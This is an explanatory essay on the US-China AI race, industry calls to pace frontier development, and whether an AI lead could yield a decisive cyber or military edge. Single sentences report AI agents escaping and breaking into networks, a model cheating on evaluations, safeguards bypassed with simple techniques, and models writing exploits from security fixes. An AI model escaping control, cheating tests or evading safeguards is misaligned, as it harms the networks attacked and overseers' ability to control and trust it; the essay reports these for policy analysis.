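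Chinese companies have also begun to act on safety. Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model that included tests by outside evaluators, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. This change is recent. An analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer.

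Researchers at Fudan University in China have analyzed Anthropic's proposal for a pause. They note that it depends on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together under effective verification, which makes both American and Chinese participation essential. They also examine what they call the company's "AI safety narrative", so they are not simply endorsing its plan.

These statements make it harder to argue that China will never take the danger seriously. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that the American story of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party is obsessed with control and has little reason to tolerate machines that threaten that control. But none of the Chinese officials quoted here has offered to let foreign inspectors into a data centre. A government can also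 worry sincerely about losing control of AI and still hope to build it first.

Outside experts had modest hopes for the talks. Before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, was slightly more hopeful, and the full title of its *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against counting them out. The institute's president, Frederick Kempe, observed that American markets reward speed and scale "but not international coordination". One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

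There is also disagreement about the dialogue's aims. MacCarthy and Schonander want it to remain a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, one that excludes export controls and does not seek an arms-control deal. Quartz (2026) reported that China also preferred technical talks to political ones. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown directly, beginning with a shared definition of the most urgent safety concerns.

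A modest agreement is more likely to survive worsening relations, and it would give officials practice in exchanging information that the other side can check. But if AI is advancing as fast as its developers expect, the two countries may not have time to build trust through a series of small agreements. A sensible first step would be to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon each side must report one, and then to test the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

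## Which other industry figures reject a race for dominance?

Many people in the technology industry now criticise the AI race, but few object, as Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang do, to one state putting itself beyond challenge. Most want AI development to slow down. Others deny that the United States and China are in a race, or say that the race is a poor reason to avoid regulation. A person can hold any of these views and still want the United States to stay ahead.

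### Supremacy as a goal

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI. In August 2023, when he headed the start-up Inflection AI, he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). They expected every government with enough resources to seek AI supremacy. They wrote that "rightly or wrongly", Washington and Beijing both saw AI as a zero-sum game whose winner would have a decisive strategic edge for decades. Each feared the other's progress more than the technology itself, so each regarded a pause as unilateral disarmament.

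They mainly doubted whether a government could control what it gained by winning this contest. They argued that outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them, and only those companies understand the systems. A Western government might therefore beat its rivals but mostly empower its own technology firms. A lead would also be hard to keep, because anyone can copy a trained model. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source developers had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size.

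Bremmer and Suleyman proposed at least three international regimes: one to establish the facts about AI's risks, one to prevent an all-out arms race, and one to manage the disruption AI causes. Companies would attend summits and sign agreements alongside governments, and developers would have to show that their systems were safe.

The essay criticises the pursuit of supremacy but stops short of saying that no state should have it. Its argument about companies also looks weaker since June 2026, when a single order from Washington froze Anthropic's most powerful models. The argument about copying has lasted better, as the disputes over distillation show. (Giving companies a seat at the table would, of course, have suited an author who ran one.)

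In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban, which would rule out one route to dominance, would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Google until 2023.

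The prohibition would cover every country, so no state could use superintelligence to dominate the others while the ban lasted. But someone could sign purely out of fear of losing control of AI, without having an opinion on the balance of power. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to a position on who should lead in less capable AI, which could still matter a great deal in a conflict.

### Is there a race with China?

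In November 2025 Suleyman announced that Microsoft was forming a team to build superintelligence, and wrote that it would "reject narratives about a race to AGI". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described very capable systems that would mostly specialise in particular fields and have limited autonomy. His leading example was a Microsoft program for medical diagnosis, which solved 85% of a set of notoriously difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Human doctors solved about 20% of them at best.

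Suleyman preferred specialised systems because he expected them to be easier to contain. He said that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer on how to contain an AI designed to keep getting smarter than people. Although he did not make this argument, specialised systems might also alarm other governments less, because a program that diagnoses rare diseases, for example, cannot find submarines. However, he also wanted to give everyone an AI companion to help with learning, planning and daily life, which sounds much more like a general system.

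Suleyman conceded that developers of less safe systems might be able to move faster, and that overcoming this would take coordination between companies and governments. He was in effect describing a race, and Microsoft was trying to do well in it. He wanted his team to be the best place in the world to build AI, "bar none", and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the announcement as a sign that the company intended to catch up with its competitors. In his post, Suleyman rejects a way of talking about AI more clearly than he rejects the competition, and he does not discuss China or military power.

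Chris Hyams, who left his job as chief executive of the recruitment site Indeed in 2025 to campaign for AI regulation, makes a more political argument. He sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that supports regulation. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, published two months before the Shenzhen meeting, Hyams (2026) called it "a self-serving con" to claim that any American slowdown would mean losing an existential race with China. He pointed out that the loudest supporters of acceleration profit from it, and that the administration warning about China had reopened sales of NVIDIA's AI chips to Chinese buyers.

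He also thinks China is too far behind to exploit a slowdown. Chinese companies own an estimated 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and he attributes much of their progress to distillation from American models. "If we slow down, they are likely to slow down," he wrote.

The 5% figure understates what Chinese developers can use, because they also rent chips abroad. The point about distillation is more interesting, and a rough calculation shows how much of it holds. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind and advancing as fast as American ones, with 40% of that speed coming from their own research and 60% from copying, which gets easier the further behind they are. If American companies halve their speed, Chinese companies eventually slow to half speed too, as Hyams predicts. But their own research still supplies 40% of the original speed, so copying has to supply only 10%,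 a sixth as much as before, and the gap shrinks from six months of today's progress to one.

| Chinese speed without copying | Result if America halves its speed |
|---|---|
| 40% of today's American speed | China slows too, but its gap shrinks from six months to one |
| 60% of today's American speed | China overtakes |
| 40%, and America stops the copying | China falls further behind |

These numbers are only illustrative, but Hyams can be right that China would slow down while his opponents are right that America would lose most of its lead. The last row is closer to what Anthropic wants.

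Hyams also draws on the early Cold War. After the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb in 1949, he writes, the United States led a global collaboration rather than publishing its nuclear technology and paying private companies to build reactors and weapons as fast as possible. This is a good argument against leaving AI to the market, but the collaboration did not stop the two governments from racing. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 200 warheads in 1949 to more than 30,000 by the mid-1960s.

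### "Pacing the Frontier"

Most of the industry's support for restraint concerns speed. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argues that companies may be close to automating AI research and that society may then need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

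Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. It had 1,134 signatories by the end of the first day. Almost a quarter of them were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total later reached 1,386. The best-known names include:

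- Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic
- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence

None of the signatories had to give up the idea of an American lead to sign. The statement is a call for the ability to slow down, and it leaves open when anyone should use it. Peter Wildeford, the critic of MAIM, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option later, with a third party to support it. A government could help develop the tools and still refuse to use them until its lead felt safe. It could also agree to an equal slowdown, which would keep the countries in the same order.

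The text is broad enough for people with different views to sign, as the signatories' comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no one would leave unilaterally. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who signed as a foreign national, wanted American support for the effort partly to protect "the liberties of the free world". Sutskever wrote that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. All three could agree on the request, although Ryan's comment would also fit a case for democratic leadership.

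In September, on the day Microsoft published a code of conduct for developing its models, Suleyman said it was time for laboratories to coordinate by "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He said that companies had discussed embedded evaluators for years without settling who would be neutral, what the evaluators would do, when they would start or how regulators would be involved. He would not say whether Microsoft was part of a safety pact that Sam Altman had hinted at.

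Disclosure would help inspectors verify a slowdown but would not itself cause one, and it could intensify a race if a government learned that it was further behind than it thought. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, went further than Suleyman and backed deliberate pacing, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He also wanted more than a few companies to have a say in governing AI.

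Among Chinese company leaders, Tang Jie of Zhipu has come closest to rejecting a race for dominance. He has called for international cooperation on recursive self-improvement, but his remark is about safety and does not address whether any state should dominate. He has not slowed his own company down. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If that is right, their leaders have little reason to discuss a decisive advantage they do not expect anyone to gain.

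### Altman and Musk

It is less clear whether Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose AI business was formerly xAI, reject a race for dominance. On 12 September 2026, both endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing within hours of publication. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year because the company had too much safety work to do. Because delaying the sale had a cost, it is better evidence that he meant what he said than a post on X.

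Altman also argued for democratic leadership in a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, three months before Amodei proposed the entente. He wrote that the world would get either a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian one, and that there was no third option. He did not retract this in September 2026. The essay he endorsed is compatible with wanting America to win, since it limits any slowdown in the democracies to the lead that American companies have over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

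Musk has argued more bluntly against an AI race between states than almost anyone else in the industry. In September 2017, he wrote on Twitter that national competition for "AI superiority" was the most likely cause of a third world war. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but he signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced his company xAI that July. Two years later, xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for work on AI and national security.

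A businessman can fear a race and still enter it if he thinks it will happen without him. But Musk's behaviour since 2017 makes it hard to tell what he would accept today. His three-word agreement with Amodei does not show whether he still objects to a state seeking superiority or only to the present speed.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, responded to the endorsements by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that it was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by an industry to shape the rules in its own favour.

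The dare is a little unfair. Herrera notes that AI executives have said companies would need the government's consent to slow down together, because an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law. One company could legally slow down alone, but the signatories' complaint is that it would then lose to the others.

Sacks is right that regulation can help established companies. An annual safety audit costing $20 million, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $40 million. Exempting small developers, as Hassabis proposes, would solve most of this problem, though it would not help a newcomer about to become a serious competitor.

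Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the objection while saying he believes Amodei is sincere. He notes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the law requires them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators paid that much by the company or its funders would depend on the people they were checking, while evaluators paid a fifth of it would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

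The programmer Robert O'Callahan, one of the signatories, answers the charge of ulterior motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He says he signed because he agrees with the statement, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. This is a reasonable answer to Sacks but not to Karpf, who accepts that Amodei is sincere and objects to letting the industry design its own supervision.

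Karpf's criticism applies less well to the July statement than to Amodei's plan. The statement's signatories ask for government support and do not specify who would supervise whom, so their proposal could lead to the kind of public enforcement Karpf wants. Most of them are also employees whose companies would probably earn less in a slowdown. Hyams replies that opponents of a slowdown have money at stake too, which is true, so both sides' arguments have to be judged on their merits.

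Some Chinese experts extend the charge of self-interest to the United States as a country. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a September report in China's state-run *Global Times*, quoted experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China and preserve "US technological hegemony". The newspaper has its own reasons to say so, but a slowdown that would end once the United States lost its lead does look that way from Beijing. The October 2025 ban would be less open to the charge because a halt would let China catch up, which the plan endorsed by Altman and Musk is meant to prevent.

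## Could a lead in AI give one state a decisive cyber or military advantage?

A state with much better AI than its rivals could probably do them great harm, above all through their computer networks. It is much less certain that it could leave a nuclear-armed rival unable to hit back. Amodei's case for a democratic lead and Schmidt's warning against a bid for monopoly both depend on that possibility. If no lead could be decisive, democracies would gain less from staying ahead than Amodei hopes, and China would have less to fear from an American project. (A government can still act on a mistaken fear, so the danger of sabotage would not disappear.)

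### The steps of a disarming cyber strike

A disarming cyber strike would use software to take away a rival's ability to fight back, so blacking out one city would not be enough. The attacker has to complete five steps, and if it fails at any of them, it faces an angry opponent that is still armed.

| Step | What the attacker needs | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws | Weaknesses in the rival's software that nobody has fixed | Strong, and from real software |
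| Reach the systems that matter | A way into power grids, military networks and command posts | Good for ordinary networks, weak for isolated military ones |
| Act on many at once | Hundreds of different systems failing within hours | Older attacks on civilian computers, made without AI |
| Keep the effect | Damage that outlasts the rival's repairs | Weak: victims of older attacks recovered in hours or days |
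| Prevent retaliation | Nearly all nuclear weapons and most other forces out of action | Conjecture |

AI has already transformed the search for software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has hardly changed, so the number exploited has grown from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026. These figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and a state planning a surprise attack would avoid using its best flaws beforehand.

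Chinese developers can find flaws this way too. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Zhipu reported that its GLM-5.3 model had discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems and network protocols. Some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old.

Flaws are repaired much more slowly than they are found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% had been fixed. Even if the ledger is slow to register repairs, an attacker has plenty of known flaws to exploit, besides any it has found in secret.

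A security fix can help attackers. Open-source developers often publish a fix before they send it to users, and a capable model can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and write an attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read the victim's files and steal saved passwords. A country with second-best AI could therefore learn from fixes to flaws that the leader's models had found.

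The leader also has to choose whether to repair the software flaws it finds or keep them secret for an attack. The United States and China run much of the same software, so an American programme that repaired flaws would also protect many Chinese computers. Keeping them secret would leave American hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who found them. Anthropic chose repair for Mythos Preview, giving trusted defenders early access through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

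### Getting in, everywhere, for long enough

Attackers usually have to get through several layers of defence to reach a valuable system. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out some multistage attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The British government's AI Security Institute has tested models on simulated company networks (The Decoder, *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*). In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into real networks, but Hugging Face contained one of the break-ins, which suggests that a competent defender still has a chance.

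Nuclear command systems are harder to attack because governments can isolate them from public networks, but isolation doesn't protect them completely. Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian plant, though someone had to carry it there, probably on a USB drive. A better model could write the malicious code faster and perhaps help recruit someone to carry it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an adversary's use of AI could pose new threats to command and control, which is a reasonable concern but far from demonstrated.

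Disabling many targets at once is difficult because the small chances of failure add up. Suppose a strike has to disable 200 separate systems and has a 95% chance of disabling each one. On average, ten will keep working, and the chance that all 200 fail is about 1 in 28,000. Even at 99% for each system, the chance of disabling all of them is only 13%.

This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently. If all 200 ran the same program, one flaw in it might disable them all, so an attacker would look for widely used software. Russian military hackers did this in June 2017, when they put malicious code called NotPetya into an update for a popular Ukrainian accounting program. It wiped computers at banks, ministries and power companies within hours, then spread abroad and hit Russian firms too. This is good evidence that one attack can do damage on a national scale without advanced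 AI. But Ukraine kept its government and its army, and the attackers could not control where the code went.

For a cyberattack to be decisive, its damage also has to last. The Danish shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's largest victims, rebuilt its network of 45,000 computers in about ten days. When hackers cut power to some 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. A few days of chaos might be enough to cover an invasion of a nearby island, but not to rule a large country indefinitely, because after the first strike the victim would disconnect its machines and repair the flaws, and the attacker would need to find new flaws.

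Physical damage would last longer. In a 2007 test, American government engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it harmful commands, and the biggest power transformers can take more than a year to replace. An AI that found ways to destroy such equipment across a whole grid would come close to the infrastructure weapon that Schmidt and his co-authors fear, though the 2007 test, which destroyed a single generator, fell far short of that.

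### Would the rival still be able to retaliate?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list "superweapons" that AI might make possible. Some would bring subnuclear dominance: a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and advanced drones. Others would threaten nuclear deterrence.

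- A "transparent ocean" would reveal where nuclear submarines are.
- AI might pinpoint every hardened mobile launcher.
- A missile defence might stop whatever the rival managed to fire.
- A "fog of war machine" would generate elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions or capabilities.

They also cite "unknown unknowns", meaning weapons nobody can foresee. Nobody can rule out such weapons, but their possibility is no basis for claiming how likely a decisive advantage is.

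Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy, so they matter most. *Against racing to AGI* identifies AI-based intelligence as one way to locate submarines, warheads and land-based missiles. AI would probably help most by combining faint signals from many sensors. But those sensors must already be in the water or overhead, and one sighting is of little use because a submarine moving at a quiet five knots could be anywhere within about 220 kilometres a day later, an area larger than England. The attacker would have to track every submarine continuously and keep a weapon near each one.

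If a rival learned to detect submarines throughout the ocean, a state that relied on them would be slow to recover. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that strategic forces take a long time to change. Construction of the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI made science five times faster, detection research would make 55 years of progress at today's pace in the 11 years it takes to build that submarine. The paper also doubts that existing systems could be credibly modified to protect them against weaknesses found by AI. This is the strongest argument that a nuclear deterrent could fail, but it depends on science as a whole speeding up in the future, a much larger change than faster progress in AI models.

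Mobile launchers are hard to hit because they can move while a missile is in flight. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and by then a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away. An attacker would need weapons that could change course on the way, or drones already waiting nearby. *Against racing to AGI* describes small autonomous drones that could quickly knock out command posts and even nuclear weapons. Ukraine demonstrated part of this capability in June 2025, when it smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and destroyed bombers at several air bases, some thousands of kilometres from the border. But the bombers were parked in the open, the operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and Russia's submarines and missile launchers were unaffected.

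The weaker side can also use AI. To protect its launchers, a state could use the "fog of war machine" to flood its enemy with convincing decoys. AI might also make early warning more accurate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) says this would make a state less likely to miss an attack. A surprise strike would then be less likely to succeed.

Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. The table uses illustrative percentages to show what would happen to a force of 300 warheads, assuming each one's fate is independent of the others.

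| Destroyed before launch | Survivors shot down | Expected to land | Chance that at least one lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 15 | Over 99% |
| 95% | 80% | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 26% |

Even the last row leaves the attacker with a one-in-four chance of losing a city, and it assumes extraordinary performance from weapons never used in war. A desperate government might still attack, but it could not count on ruling its rival without heavy losses. As with a cyber strike, a shared weakness would improve the attacker's odds. If all 300 warheads depended on the same faulty communication system, the attacker might be able to stop them all at once.

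The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed or cut off its leadership. *Out of the Loop Again* describes such systems as insurance against a first strike on command and communications. They make a disarming strike less likely to work but an accidental nuclear war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that governments with less time to decide may leave launch decisions to AI. A state's lead in AI could therefore increase the danger to everyone without giving that state control over others.

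### How far ahead is the leader?

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the cyber abilities the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes earlier tests that put two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

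These numbers are only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, because they compare open-weight models with closed ones and laboratories in both countries may have better models that they have not released. Still, they offer little evidence of a secure lead. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 only four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues judge that it can also build complete attacks on its own. They bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

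Anthropic has an interest in warning people about a competitor, but governments have reached similar conclusions. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that they can no longer confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. A six-month lead would still be useful to an attacker, because the ability to build the same weapon months later would do little for a defender that had already been attacked.

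### Could AI research widen the gap?

A lead of months could grow if AI sped up the leader's research. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating this. It estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and that its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

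Outsiders can't check the main evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. This implies that Anthropic thinks other developers could use its methods, so its lead depends partly on keeping them secret. The published measure also comes from benchmarks, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to war planning or submarine detection.

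Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the result is more dramatic than it sounds (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra reasons that AI progress comes from better methods and more training compute, so if only the methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up requires nine times as much effective labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

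If better models speed up research further, the process could compound, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The outcome depends mainly on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

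Whether acceleration widens a lead depends on who else accelerates. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and doubles its rate of progress for a year.

| Rival's speed | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival would need to cover that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 18 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 12 | 8 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 3 months |

The lead triples in the top row, but in the bottom row the time gap shrinks even though the leader's models are improving faster than ever. Chinese laboratories can also use AI for research, and they can copy some of what American models have learned. The cyber lag that AISI measured narrowed in 2026, which fits the lower rows better, but a comparison of released models would miss a breakthrough that a laboratory kept secret.

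Google DeepMind's evidence points against a runaway lead. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it end to end. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google has as much talent and compute as almost anyone, so its experience is a good reason to doubt that every leading developer's research is about to accelerate sharply. It doesn't refute METR's finding, since Anthropic may use AI better, which would be a small example of how one developer could get further ahead of another.

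Google's account had changed by the end of November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that the laboratory attributed Gemini's recent advances to recursive self-improvement, and that AI agents controlled part of the compute used to develop new models. The two statements may describe different periods or use different definitions of self-improvement. Owen and Bye (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asking AI agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. AI can apparently help researchers work much faster before it can replace them.

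A rival might also learn about an acceleration too late to respond. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The public learned this in November, nearly four months later, and some estimates put the whole lead at about that length.

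### From better models to usable weapons

A lead in AI models gives a state only an opportunity to build weapons. Its armed forces still have to make the equipment, test it, train people to use it and put it where they need it. Even when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it had few of them and could not dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 until May 1949.

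A simple formula shows how much depends on the kind of weapon. The time during which the leader has a weapon that its rival cannot counter is

*W* = *L* + *R* − *D*

where *L* is the leader's advantage in models, *R* is how long the rival needs to field a defence once it has a comparable model, and *D* is how long the leader needs to turn its model into a working weapon. All the figures below are in months, and are illustrative.

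| Weapon | *R* | *D* | *W* with a 6-month lead | *W* with an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon | 3 | 2 | 7 | 19 |
| Large drone force | 18 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| National missile defence | 24 | 72 | None | None |

Software gives the leader its best chance of a decisive advantage because an army can copy a program in seconds. Anthropic expects governments to field new AI capabilities within weeks, which is plausible for cyberweapons but much less plausible for thousands of interceptors or a network of undersea sensors. Those need factories and ships, and a rival could see them coming and start to counter them long before they were finished, for example by building more missiles.

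The formula's result would change if AI designed weapons and ran factories so well that *D* fell from years to months. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this. They describe superintelligence as a way to fast-track all future military innovation, and compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Such a drop in *D* would make a strategic monopoly much more credible, but evidence for faster AI research doesn't show that shipyards will speed up too. A surprise cyberattack that paralyses a country for days is far easier to imagine with the AI of 2026, but a nuclear-armed victim would have those days to decide how to respond.

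## Where do these leaders agree with the entente argument, and where do they part from it?

Schmidt's paper, Hassabis and the entente argument differ more over what a country should do with a lead in AI than over how powerful AI may become. The entente column below is based on the essays Amodei wrote before he called for a slowdown in September 2026.

| Question | Schmidt's paper | Hassabis | The entente argument |
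|---|---|---|---|
| Can a lead be decisive? | Yes, if AI takes over AI research | He has not addressed this directly | Probably, since a balance of power in AI may not last |
| Should a state seek a decisive lead? | No | He opposes the race but wants democracies to lead | Democracies should seek military superiority and may make it durable |
| How will rivals react? | They will sabotage the project | They will rush too, unless everyone slows down | They will end up isolated and accept a deal |
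| What are cyber and military capabilities for? | Stopping anyone's bid for monopoly, and ordinary defence | He supports AI for national security but has no published doctrine | Deterring autocracies and outmatching them |
| Should chips be denied to China? | Export controls, aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states | Unclear | Yes |
| What is the end state? | A standoff, then inspections, then joint development | International standards and shared benefits | A growing democratic coalition that rivals stop resisting |

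### Common ground

None of these leaders wants the United States to stop developing AI while China continues. Hassabis has said that a pause by the West alone would achieve nothing, and Schmidt and his co-authors expect any voluntary moratorium to fail. Like Amodei, Schmidt and his co-authors also want the armed forces to adopt AI-enabled weapons. Hassabis endorsed the principles that let Google work on national security.

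"Superintelligence Strategy", which Schmidt co-wrote with Hendrycks, and Amodei's entente argument both support export controls, but for different reasons. The paper supports them to keep chips from terrorists, while Amodei supports them to keep Chinese laboratories from catching up. Hendrycks could therefore count a Shanghai data centre with 50,000 advanced chips as a success if all the chips were registered and open to inspection, but Amodei would count it as a failure. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its strong models in January 2025, Amodei wrote that export controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line quoted by ChinaTalk. Beijing might help to enforce the kind of controls Hendrycks wants, but it has no reason to help enforce Amodei's.

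Hassabis's position on chips is harder to establish. He endorsed Amodei's September essay, which asks for the controls. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his post, which does not mention the controls and refers instead to his own proposal for a standards body. This is too little evidence to count him as a supporter of denying chips to China.

### Does superiority prevent a war or provoke one?

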